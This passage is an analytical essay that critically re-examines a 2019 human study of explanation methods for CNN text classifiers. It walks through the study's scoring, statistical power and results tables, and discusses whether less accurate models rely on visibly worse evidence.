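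The researchers grew the trees with CART, an algorithm that picks each question to reduce Gini impurity. If the classes in a group of texts have shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the group's impurity is 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ². A group split evenly between two classes has an impurity of 0.5, and a group of one class has 0. Suppose 100 texts reach a question and the network classifies 50 of them as positive. If 40 of the texts exceed the question's threshold and 36 of those are positive, their impurity is 0.18. The other 60 include 14 positive texts, for an impurity of 0.36. The weighted average falls from 0.50 to 0.29, so the question is useful. After growing a tree, they used the validation set to prune branches that fitted the training texts too closely.

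The researchers assigned each filter to the class whose score had the highest correlation with the filter's values across the training texts, because the tree's questions don't show which class a filter is evidence for. To explain a prediction, they ran the text through the tree for the predicted class. Whenever a filter value exceeded the threshold in a question, they recorded the phrase that produced the value. The phrase counted as evidence if the filter belonged to the predicted class, and as counter-evidence otherwise.

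One example in the appendix is a computer science abstract about "mnesor theory", which applies vectors to artificial intelligence. The network assigned the abstract to mathematics with a probability of 0.552. The tree's evidence was two largely overlapping phrases, "Addition becomes idempotent and" and "becomes idempotent and multiplication", and its counter-evidence was "vectors to artificial". The trees gave an average of 2.00 phrases per explanation for reviews and 1.77 for abstracts, so participants often saw fewer than the three phrases that other methods supplied.

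The trees only approximate the networks. Their macro F1 against the networks' predictions was 0.85 for the well-trained Amazon model and 0.82 for the one-epoch model, and 0.89 and 0.84 for the two ArXiv models. When a tree and its network disagree, the explanation describes how to reach an answer the network did not give. Assigning each filter to one class is also a simplification, because the middle layer can make the same filter support one class in one text and a different class in another.

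### The question and the score

Comparing the two models was the first of the study's three tasks. The other two were guessing a text's class from the evidence alone and deciding cases in which the model was uncertain. In the comparison task, a participant saw one text, the class both models had given it, and each model's top three pieces of evidence, but not the probability either model assigned to that class. The participant then chose the more reasonable model and said whether they were confident, or said they had no preference.

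An explanation method scores 1 when a person confidently picks the well-trained model and 0.5 when they pick it but are unsure. It scores −1 or −0.5 in the same way when they pick the weakened model, and 0 when they have no preference. Suppose three people see LIME's explanations of a review. One confidently picks the well-trained model, another picks the weakened model but is unsure, and the third has no preference. LIME's score for this review is (1 − 0.5 + 0)/3, or about 0.17. Its score for the dataset is the average over all the reviews.

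This average combines how often people were right with how sure they felt, so different results can produce the same score. A score of 0.10 could come from 55 right and 45 wrong answers if everyone was confident, or from 60 right and 40 wrong if everyone was unsure.

For each dataset, the researchers chose 100 texts, half of which both models had classified correctly and half of which both had classified wrongly. Testing nine methods on each text gave 900 questions. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question about a review. Understanding the abstracts requires some knowledge of their subjects, so the researchers recruited graduates and postgraduate students in computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering, with one person answering each question. Over all three tasks, 367 people took part for the reviews and 121 for the abstracts, and each person gave about 22 answers on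 average.

With these sample sizes, the test can detect only fairly large differences. If answers are spread evenly over the five options, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.71. The average of 100 answers then has a standard error of about 0.07, so two methods tested on the abstracts must differ by roughly 0.2 to make chance an unlikely explanation. For the reviews, with three answers to each question, the standard error could be as low as 0.04, but it is larger if the same features of a text influenced the workers.

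The random baselines show this noise directly. A random method ignores the model, so its two lists are interchangeable, and no one can use them to do better than chance in the long run. Any nonzero baseline score is therefore due to chance.

Participants also had much less evidence than in the newsgroup test, where each person saw six documents before choosing. Here they based each choice on a single text and at most three fragments per model. A signal that is weak in one text can still help someone who reads several. If each text gives a 60 percent chance of picking the better model, the majority of nine independent choices will be right 73 percent of the time. An engineer who studies many explanations could therefore still learn something from them, even if participants scored low on this test.

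Each dataset had only one kind of weakened model, so the Amazon and ArXiv tests differ in how the model was weakened as well as in the type of text, the number of classes, the participants' expertise and the number of answers per question. Any of these could explain a difference in results. Training a one-epoch model on the ArXiv abstracts and a narrow model on the Amazon reviews, for instance one limited to a single kind of product, would have separated the effect of the weakening method from the other differences.

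### Texts on which both models agree

The researchers used only texts that both models had put in the same class, so that participants could not pick the better model by its answers. On these texts the two models are either both right or both wrong, so they are equally accurate. Participants also saw no probabilities, so they could tell the models apart only by the evidence.

How many texts this leaves depends on how far the models' errors overlap. For the Amazon reviews, where the F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.81 are also the accuracies, independent errors would give these shares:

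| | One-epoch model right | One-epoch model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained model right | 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.729 | 0.90 × 0.19 = 0.171 |
| Well-trained model wrong | 0.10 × 0.81 = 0.081 | 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.019 |

The models would agree on 74.8 percent of reviews and disagree on 25.2 percent. Only the well-trained model would be right on 17.1 percent of all reviews, and only the one-epoch model on 8.1 percent. The 9-point difference is the entire gap in accuracy between them. This holds however the errors overlap, because texts that both models get right or both get wrong affect their scores equally. The filter therefore removes every text on which one model does better than the other, so participants have to identify the weaker model from texts that both models classify the same way.

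Two models' errors usually overlap more than they would if they were independent, because some texts are hard for any model. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) describes a similar comparison, in which Mechanical Turk workers saw two copies of a film review with different sentences highlighted and chose the copy that better supported the classification. The two networks were right on 88.5 and 90.0 percent of 200 test reviews, and the workers saw only the 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. Both networks were therefore wrong on 9 reviews, about four times the 2.3 expected if their errors were independent. If the Amazon models' errors overlap in a similar way, both would be wrong on clearly more than the 1.9 percent of reviews expected under independence, but on no more than 10 percent, the well-trained model's error rate.

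There were enough suitable texts, since even 1.9 percent of the 100,000 reviews is 1,900. The abstracts have three classes, so both models can be wrong and still predict different classes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.9 percent (0.06 × 0.15) of the 30,000 abstracts, or 270. If they chose the same wrong class half the time, about 135 would remain, more than the 50 required.

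But taking half the texts from the shared errors makes the sample very different from what a user would see. If the two models' errors were independent, only about 2.5 percent of the reviews they agree on would be shared errors, compared with 50 percent in the test. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also report the two halves separately, and the scores for correctly classified texts are closer to everyday use.

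The shared errors also make the question harder to interpret. A participant who sees both models label an enthusiastic review negative has to decide which one had better reasons for its wrong answer. She gets credit for choosing the well-trained model, but a better model may not have better reasons when it is wrong. She might sensibly prefer the evidence that looks more negative, or the evidence that makes the mistake easier to understand.

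The filter also excludes from the correctly classified half the quarter of computer science abstracts that the narrow model missed. The remaining abstracts probably include a larger share with vocabulary from the model's own subtopic, where its evidence may be perfectly sensible. Its most distinctive mistake, labelling computer science as mathematics, can appear only among the shared errors, and only when the well-trained model made the same mistake.

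### How much a model learns in one epoch

The effect of one epoch depends on the size of the training set. One epoch covers 100,000 examples for the reviews. For the ArXiv abstracts, it would cover 18,000 if the reported size is per class and 6,000 if it is not. With batches of 32, that is 3,125 weight updates for the reviews and about 560 or 190 for the abstracts. One epoch could therefore have produced a much weaker model on the abstracts than on the reviews.

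It also depends on what the network has learned beforehand. In the 2019 networks, only the word vectors came from earlier training, and the filters and later layers had to learn from the labelled examples. Many later classifiers start from a pretrained encoder such as BERT, a network that has already learned much about language from large amounts of unlabelled text. Engineers then fine-tune the encoder, which means they continue training it on labelled examples.

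Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned three such encoders, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, for up to four epochs on four standard datasets, with three seeds each. On 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, one epoch gave macro F1 scores from 0.927 to 0.948. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's well-trained model was trained on four times as many reviews for eight epochs and reached 0.90. The comparison is rough because film and product reviews may differ in difficulty, but one epoch clearly did not leave these encoders underfitted the way it did the CNN. On AG News, which has 120,000 training examples of news articles in four categories, all three encoders scored about 0.94 after one epoch.

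Valdes Gonzalez selected the first epoch in every experiment, but this does not show that further training was useless. The rule for choosing an epoch was

*S* = *F*(validation) − |*F*(training) − *F*(validation)|

where *F* is macro F1. The second term penalises any gap between the two scores, and that gap usually widens as training continues. Suppose a model scores 0.96 in training and 0.94 in validation after one epoch, and 0.99 and 0.945 after three. *S* falls from 0.92 to 0.90, so the rule picks the first epoch even though the model is slightly better after the third. Valdes Gonzalez does add that validation performance itself typically peaked within the first epoch.

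Repeating the Amazon test with a pretrained encoder and the same one-epoch rule might therefore mean comparing two good models. It would be better to set the performance gap in advance and let the amount of training vary. The experimenter could measure macro F1 every few dozen weight updates and save the model when it first reaches 0.81, which for an encoder may happen well before the end of the first epoch. LIME would work unchanged, but Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees would need to be replaced because both rely on the filters of a CNN.

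Large language models that classify from a written prompt may have no task training to cut short. In Valdes Gonzalez's experiments, GPT-4o scored 0.961 on the IMDB reviews without any labelled examples. Topic-restricted training does not depend on counting epochs and may carry over better to fine-tuned encoders. But an encoder's pretraining data probably included texts about algorithms and logic, so training it only on Computation and Language abstracts might weaken it less than it weakened the CNN.

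## What participants could and could not tell apart

Participants did little better than guessing when they tried to pick the well-trained model. On the Amazon reviews, where the weakened model had trained for one epoch, no explanation method scored above 0.07 overall on the scale from −1 to 1. For the ArXiv abstracts, the weakened model had trained on only narrow topics. Participants did better there only on abstracts that both models had classified correctly, where the phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT scored 0.24 and 0.22.

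| Method | Amazon, all | Amazon, both right | Amazon, both wrong | ArXiv, all | ArXiv, both right | ArXiv, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (W) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Random (N) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| LIME (W) | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LRP (W) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| LRP (N) | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
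| DeepLIFT (W) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeepLIFT (N) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (N) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Decision trees (N) | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Each "both right" or "both wrong" score covers 50 texts. Three crowd workers responded to each Amazon review, so each Amazon score averages 150 answers. An ArXiv score averages only 50, because each abstract had just one student or graduate responding.

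### Reviews and the one-epoch model

Grad-CAM-Text had the highest overall score on the reviews, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no significant difference between it and the other methods, including the two random baselines. Its score of 0.07 means that 53 or 54 percent of answers were right, if every answer was confident. The average score across all nine methods was 0.01. For most methods, individual scores were symmetrical around zero, so people chose the weakened model about as often, and about as confidently, as the well-trained one.

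The workers did not agree with one another either. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P* is the share of pairs of workers who gave the same answer to a question and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa was 0.050 for the five possible answers, and 0.054 when the researchers ignored how confident people were. Suppose workers chose each model 45 percent of the time and had no preference 10 percent of the time. Two workers would then agree by chance on 41.5 percent of questions, and a kappa of 0.054 would raise this to only about 45 percent.

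The low agreement suggests that most of the time the workers saw nothing that clearly favoured either model. If one model's evidence had looked better for a misleading reason, they might have scored badly but would have tended to make the same choice. Kappa covers all nine methods, including the random ones, so agreement on the better explanations may have been slightly higher.

### Abstracts and the narrow model

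A score of 0.24 over 50 abstracts is a total of 12 points. If every answer was confident, 31 people correctly picked the well-trained model, or 62 percent, and 19 picked the narrow one. If everyone was unsure, the same score would require 37 right answers, or 74 percent. Both figures are well below the roughly 90 percent in Ribeiro and colleagues' easier newsgroup test.

LRP and DeepLIFT give nearly the same explanations, so the scores of 0.24 and 0.22 are not two independent successes. Their word versions also give nearly the same explanations, yet on correctly classified abstracts LRP (W) scored −0.01 and DeepLIFT (W) scored 0.13. That gap of 0.14 and the random baselines, which scored as low as −0.17, give an idea of how much chance affects the scores.

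The decision trees scored −0.22 on the same abstracts, about as far below zero as DeepLIFT (N) was above it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suspect this is because people prefer explanations with more fragments, and the better model's tree usually gave fewer. This preference could not have raised LRP (N)'s score, because LRP (N) gave three phrases for each model. But the trees' result suggests that a score can move away from zero for reasons unrelated to the quality of the evidence.

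### How large a difference the test could detect

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) defines an experiment's power as the probability that it will find a significant result if a real effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. If 65 percent of all people prefer one of two systems, an experiment with 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80 percent of the time, but one with 25 people will do so only about 30 percent of the time.

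Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni do not report a power calculation. The rough estimate below is not theirs, and it depends on an assumed spread of scores. For a significance level of 5 percent and 80 percent power, the smallest detectable score is about

2.8 × *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of a single answer and *n* the number of answers. The estimate takes *s* as 0.71, the value for evenly spread answers. For the difference between two methods, the result is √2 times larger. Three workers who judge the same review are not fully independent, so the Amazon figures assume a correlation of 0.05 between their scores, in line with the measured kappa. This raises the variance by 10 percent.

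| Comparison | Amazon | ArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| One method against chance, 50 texts | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| One method against chance, 100 texts | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Two methods against each other, 50 texts | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Two methods against each other, 100 texts | 0.17 | 0.28 |

If nearly all the answers were confident, *s* would be close to 1 and all these figures would be about 40 percent higher. The random baselines provide a check on the assumption. Their four ArXiv scores for 50 texts lie a typical distance of 0.12 from zero, but the assumption implies 0.10, so the ArXiv figures may be slightly too low.

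This study was not unusually small. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation and describes most such experiments as too small to detect slight differences between models. Card and colleagues reach the same conclusion about typical studies in which people rate the output of language systems.

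The near-zero scores therefore mean more for the reviews than for the abstracts. Grad-CAM-Text's overall score of 0.07 on the reviews has a margin of error of about 0.08, so its true score is probably no higher than 0.15. If every participant was confident, a score of 0.15 would mean about 58 percent of answers were correct. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that existing methods apparently cannot reveal the underfitted network's irrational behaviour to lay users. The data support the narrower claim that three fragments from a single review give a lay reader little or no help in choosing between these two networks. The scores cannot establish whether the underfitted network behaved irrationally.

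The researchers conclude that, for the abstracts, LRP (N) and DeepLIFT (N) can help people identify the poor model "to some extent". A score based on 50 answers differs significantly from zero if it reaches about 0.20, so 0.24 is significant. But the ArXiv test gave 14 such scores, not counting the baselines. If no method had worked and the scores were independent, there would still have been about an 11 percent chance of at least one score reaching 0.24.

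Even if the effect is real, it is probably smaller than 0.24. Card and colleagues point out that significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect. Suppose LRP (N)'s true score on these abstracts is 0.10. A positive score would have to reach 0.20 to be significant, so only a lucky sample would produce one, and it would be at least twice the true value. To detect a true score of 0.10 with 80 percent power, the researchers would have needed about 390 answers for each method.

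The scores also do not support a ranking of the methods. LRP (N) was the best of the nine on the abstracts and the worst on the reviews. If all nine had the same true score, the gap between the highest and lowest overall scores would average about 0.13 on the reviews and 0.21 on the abstracts. The actual gaps were 0.14 and 0.25. Only the correctly classified abstracts had a gap clearly larger than expected, at 0.46 compared with an expected 0.30. Almost half of that gap comes from the decision trees' negative score.

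Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude more cautiously that using explanations to reveal a model's behaviour is challenging and that no method achieved impressive results, which fits both datasets. The difference between the models may also have been too small for participants to notice. In an experiment in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), people clearly picked the better of two text models when the other was poor, but found the choice much harder when the other was only moderately worse and both roughly matched human beliefs. The gap in that harder case was still about 20 points of F1, compared with 9 points in the 2019 study.

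### When both models were wrong

No method stood out on the misclassified texts in either dataset. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that the evidence for a wrong prediction is usually unconvincing, even from a well-trained network, unless the experimenter includes only high-confidence predictions. A participant who sees two unconvincing lists of evidence has little reason to prefer either.

This is plausible, but the scores are too noisy to show that the misclassified abstracts were harder to judge. LRP (N) scored 0.25 lower on them than on the correctly classified abstracts, and DeepLIFT (N) 0.32 lower. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.14, so the first could well be due to chance. The second is harder to attribute to chance, though the two methods produced nearly the same explanations. Repeating the comparison with only high-confidence mistakes would test the researchers'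 explanation directly.

### Guessing the class from the evidence

Several methods did very well in the same study's second task. This task used only the well-trained model and texts for which it gave its predicted class a probability above 0.9. Participants saw the top three pieces of evidence without the text and guessed the class. The scale was the same, but an answer counted as right if it matched the model's prediction, even when the model was wrong.

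| Method | Amazon, all | Amazon, model right | Amazon, model wrong | ArXiv, all | ArXiv, model right | ArXiv, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (W) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random (N) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| LIME (W) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| LRP (W) | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| LRP (N) | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
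| DeepLIFT (W) | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| DeepLIFT (N) | 0.23 | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (N) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees (N) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

LIME scored about 0.7 on both datasets, which means about 85 percent of guesses were right if everyone was confident. In the comparison task, it scored −0.02 and 0.03. A method can therefore justify a model's predictions well without helping people notice that another model is worse.

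The reason is probably that the two tasks require different evidence. LIME picks words by testing the effect of removing them, so the words usually have an obvious connection to the predicted class, which is all the guessing task requires. The comparison task also requires the evidence for one model to look worse than the evidence for the other. The one-epoch model was right on 81 percent of reviews and presumably relied on ordinary words of praise and complaint for many of them. If LIME finds such words for both models, the participant sees two sensible lists and cannot choose between them.

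Some of LIME's success at the guessing task may come from easier texts, because the texts in that task had to meet a confidence limit and those in the comparison task did not. Still, the high scores make it unlikely that careless workers or an insensitive scale explain the failure on the reviews. Workers recruited in the same way agreed much more often in the guessing task, with a kappa of 0.274, or 0.371 when the researchers ignored confidence.

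LIME was also persuasive when the model was wrong, with a score of 0.64 on both datasets. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count this as a success, because a convincing explanation of a mistake can help an engineer understand it and add training examples to correct it. But a user who sees only the evidence would usually believe the wrong answer.

Random phrases from abstracts scored 0.29, higher than the 0.26 for single words picked by LRP or DeepLIFT. A few phrases from an abstract are likely to include a term from its subject, while a single word often means little without the words around it. The researchers therefore recommend showing the context of the words that LRP and DeepLIFT select.

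### Correcting uncertain predictions

In the third task, participants tried to identify the true class of texts that the well-trained model was unsure about, meaning its highest probability was below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and the top three pieces of evidence and counter-evidence, but not the text. They could not answer that they had no preference.

| Method | Amazon, all | Amazon, model right | Amazon, model wrong | ArXiv, all | ArXiv, model right | ArXiv, model wrong |
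|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (W) | 0.05 | 0.53 | −0.43 | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| Random (N) | −0.01 | 0.54 | −0.55 | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| LIME (W) | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.02 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
| LRP (W) | −0.02 | 0.50 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| LRP (N) | 0.08 | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.17 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| DeepLIFT (W) | −0.03 | 0.47 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| DeepLIFT (N) | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.49 | 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
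| Grad-CAM-Text (N) | 0.05 | 0.51 | −0.42 | 0.06 | 0.56 | −0.45 |
| Decision trees (N) | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.29 | −0.50 |

Workers mostly followed the model's prediction, whichever method supplied the explanation. Their scores were therefore positive when the model was right and negative when it was wrong, and these nearly cancelled out because each case made up half the texts. Agreement among the workers was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.499 ignoring confidence. But random words produced almost the same pattern of scores as real explanations, so the workers probably agreed mainly because they had all seen the same predicted class and probabilities.

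Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that LRP (N) works fairly well for this purpose. It scored 0.17 on the abstracts, 0.15 above random phrases. That lead is about one and a half standard errors if answers vary as much as in the power estimate. In one of its successes, the model gave a computer science abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and only 0.07 for computer science. Oddly, LRP (N)'s evidence for physics was "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients". Bandits and policy gradients are machine learning topics, and the participant confidently chose computer science.

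### The size of the decision trees

The researchers also used the decision trees to compare the models without participants. They counted each tree's nodes (its questions and final answers) and suggested that a larger tree reflects a more complex network.

| Model | Nodes in each tree |
|---|---|
| Amazon, well-trained | 5,535 and 5,537 |
| Amazon, one epoch | 6,405 and 6,369 |
| ArXiv, well-trained | 363, 565 and 325 |
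| ArXiv, narrow topics | 107, 263 and 237 |

The narrow model's trees have about half as many nodes in total as the well-trained model's. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think this is because the narrow model had fewer patterns to learn. But the one-epoch model's trees are about 15 percent larger than those of its well-trained counterpart. An engineer therefore could not tell from tree size alone which of two models was worse.

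## Does a less accurate classifier rely on visibly worse evidence?

A model that makes more mistakes does not necessarily rely on evidence that looks worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni assumed in their comparison that a poor model is more likely to base its decisions on words that do little to separate the classes. If that is wrong for a particular pair of models, even a perfect explanation method shown to a perfect reader would score close to zero.

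### Three possible causes of a score near zero

The two models may have used mostly the same evidence. The explanation method may have shown the wrong evidence for one or both of them. Or the explanations may have shown a real difference that people could not judge because they knew too little about the subject or saw too few fragments.

One score cannot separate these causes. Let *a* be the share of texts on which the better model used visibly better evidence, *b* the share of those on which the method showed the difference, and *c* the share of those on which the participant noticed it and chose accordingly. If everyone is confident and all other answers cancel out, the expected score is *a* × *b* × *c*. When one of these shares is 0.1 and the other two are 0.9, the score is about 0.08, whichever share is low. The best overall score on the Amazon reviews was 0.07, which could have come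 either from nearly identical models explained well to attentive participants or from very different models and a method that rarely showed the difference.

The study's other results narrow down the cause only a little. LIME did well when participants guessed the class from the evidence, so it was finding words that were related to the class and that people could interpret. But that task used only the well-trained model, so it doesn't show how well LIME described the weakened one. The low agreement among workers fits all three causes.

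A method may also describe one model better than the other. *How to Probe* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that the quality of explanations depended strongly on how the final classification layer was trained, even though that layer held less than a tenth of the model's weights. The final layers of the two Amazon models were trained for different lengths of time, which could explain some of the difference between their explanations. Poor explanations of a weak model may also be harder to detect. In *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), the quality scores of the best and worst explanations were closer for an undertrained network than for a fully trained one.

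Automatic tests can mislead when a model classifies unfamiliar texts, as the narrow ArXiv model did. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on one collection of texts and tested it on others. They measured comprehensiveness, which is how much masking the most important words lowers the probability of the predicted class.

| Test data for a model trained on Yelp reviews | F1 | Comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT | Comprehensiveness, random words |
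|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Sentences labelled for sentiment (SST) | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

DeepLIFT's faithfulness score rises where the model gets worse, but the score for random words rises by the same amount, so DeepLIFT's lead is 0.04 in every row. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend comparing every method with a random baseline. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) used the same pairs of datasets but found higher scores on familiar texts, except for Yelp.

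### Winning for the wrong reason

A clearly positive score is also ambiguous. The preference for longer lists, which may have lowered the decision trees' scores, would raise the score of any method that listed more fragments for the better model, even if those fragments were no better.

Participants in the 2019 study said they sometimes marked down evidence that was highlighted in a strange way. Several of the methods produce fragments that run across the end of a sentence, such as "topologies. This paper". If a method did this more often for the weakened model, people would tend to choose the well-trained model because its evidence was easier to read. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) argues more broadly that human ratings, including those in the 2019 study, mostly measure what people find reasonable and appealing.

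Odd-looking evidence can also come from the explanation method. Brandl (2024) studied four language models in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* and found that attribution methods tend to emphasise structural and formatting tokens (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). A participant who sees a colon at the top of a list can't tell whether the model relied on it or the method put it there. If the method does this more often for one model than the other, the score will move away from zero even if the two models' evidence is equally good.

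### What the decision trees suggest

The decision trees that imitated the networks give indirect evidence about whether the paired models worked in similar ways. The trees for the one-epoch Amazon model were about 15 percent larger than those for the well-trained model. If the network had learned only a few crude cues in one epoch, its trees should have been smaller.

The gap of about 850 nodes between the models is too large to come from arbitrary choices in the tree-building algorithm. With only two classes, the "positive" and "negative" trees have the same task with the answers swapped, so only those choices should make their sizes differ. The two trees differ by 2 nodes for the well-trained model and 36 for the one-epoch model. Another pair of training runs might still give a different result.

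The narrow ArXiv model's trees were smaller than the well-trained model's, by 71 percent for computer science, 53 percent for mathematics and 27 percent for physics. This pattern makes sense if a few terms about language are enough to recognise a Computation and Language abstract.

However, tree size is a weak guide to the evidence itself. The trees copy only the layers after pooling, and about 80 percent of the trainable weights are in the filters before it. A tree's size therefore measures how complicated it is to combine the filter values. Two networks with trees of the same size could respond to entirely different phrases.

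The trees also imitate the models poorly. Trees for the well-trained Amazon model matched its output about 85 percent of the time, while the correct labels matched it 90 percent of the time. For the one-epoch model, the trees matched about 82 percent of the time and the correct labels about 81 percent.

The trees for the one-epoch model were thus larger and copied it less well. This may be because more of the model's decisions were close, so small differences in many filter values determined the outcome. A tree needs many questions to follow such decisions, even if the network has learned nothing extra. The larger trees therefore suggest that the one-epoch model was not very simple, but they do not show that it used evidence as good as the well-trained model's.

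For the abstracts, the tree sizes may partly reflect the texts used to grow the trees. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni grew each tree from a network's predictions on training texts, but they do not say whether they used narrow or broad abstracts for the narrow model's trees. If they used narrow ones, the trees only had to separate papers on language, dynamical systems and quantum physics, which would take few questions regardless of what the network had learned. That would also help explain why these trees copied the network less accurately on the full test set. Growing both models' trees on the same broad abstracts would remove this doubt.

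The researchers also take the much larger Amazon trees as a sign that judging sentiment is more complex than recognising a subject. That may be true, but the Amazon training set was at least five times as large, and trees usually grow with the number of examples.

A more direct check would be to count how often an explanation method lists the same fragments for the one-epoch model and the well-trained model, and compare that overlap with the overlap between two well-trained models that differ only in seed. If the first overlap were as high as the second, people would have had almost nothing to judge. The study does not report such a count.

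### One epoch may be enough for the obvious words

There is a good theoretical reason to expect an underfitted sentiment classifier to use sensible words. Consider a simple classifier that has one weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a review and turns the sum into a probability *p* that the review is positive. After each review, training changes the weight of word *j* by

Δ*w*ⱼ = η(*y* − *p*)*x*ⱼ

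where *y* is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, *x*ⱼ is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not, and η is the learning rate. At the start, *p* is ½ for every review. Each positive review that contains the word raises its weight by η/2, and each negative review lowers it by the same amount.

Suppose that "great" occurs in 25,000 positive and 10,000 negative training reviews, and "rubbery" in 10 positive and 30 negative ones. If *p* stayed near ½, one epoch would raise the weight of "great" by 7,500η and lower that of "rubbery" by only 10η. In practice, *p* moves toward the correct answer as the common words gain weight, so their weights grow more slowly and later epochs do more to adjust the weights of rarer words. The 2019 networks have filters instead of one weight per word, and the Adam algorithm rescales each step, so the imbalance was probably less extreme in those networks.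 Still, the weights of common words that clearly favour one class change much faster early in training.

Experiments on other kinds of data support this order of learning. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, showed that image classifiers first use simple statistics of their inputs, such as averages and correlations between pairs of values, and use more complex patterns only later in training. The nearest equivalent of an average in text is how often each word occurs in each class. *Position* (2026), a review of research on training, cites evidence that a language model's predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early in training. The paper warns that models may learn such patterns first because they are very common in the data, not because they are simple. Both explanations predict the same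 order for product reviews, because words like "great" are both simple and common.

On this view, the later epochs mainly improve how the network handles rarer words, phrases such as "not what I wanted", and reviews that mix praise with complaint. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that many Amazon reviews are mixed in this way, so a classifier has to weigh several parts of the text. A list of three fragments does not show how it weighs them. The explanations for both models might list "great" as evidence for a positive rating, even if the one-epoch model gives it too much weight compared with a complaint later in the review. Participants saw neither the attributions nor the counter-evidence, so they couldn't have noticed the error.

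### How attributions change during training

Recent work has followed attributions from one epoch to the next. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small pretrained encoders, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs. One task was to classify the sentiment of sentences, and the other was to decide whether a sentence answers a question. After each epoch, Dhayalkar ranked the words of 500 validation examples by the size of their attributions (gradient multiplied by input) and calculated the drift since the previous epoch:

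*D*ₜ = 1 − ρₜ

where ρₜ is the average rank correlation between the attributions after epoch *t* and those after the epoch before. If the ranking of the words doesn't change at all, the drift is 0.

Drift fell early in training. Dhayalkar also reports that the evidence stabilised at epoch 3 in every run, but this follows almost entirely from the fall in drift and the preprint's definition of stability. The preprint counts the evidence as stable from the first epoch at which the average of the current drift and the next one is no higher than the median of all four drift values. If drift falls steadily, that median is the average of *D*₃ and *D*₄. The average of *D*₂ and *D*₃ is higher, so epoch 3 is always the first to meet the definition.

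*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers traced its mistakes in following instructions back to parts of the prompt, the attributions changed most between two early checkpoints of fine-tuning. The model generated answers instead of assigning classes, so the parallel is loose.

In these results, a model stopped early ranks words differently from the finished model, which seems to count against the idea that one epoch is enough. But drift depends on the order of all the words, and participants in the 2019 study saw only the top three fragments. If the three strongest words in a 20-word sentence keep their places while the other 17 are shuffled at random, the rank correlation averages about 0.39, a drift of 0.61, yet a reader shown only the top three words would see no change. Measuring the overlap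 of the top few words after each epoch would be more informative for model-comparison tests.

### Narrow training changes which words count

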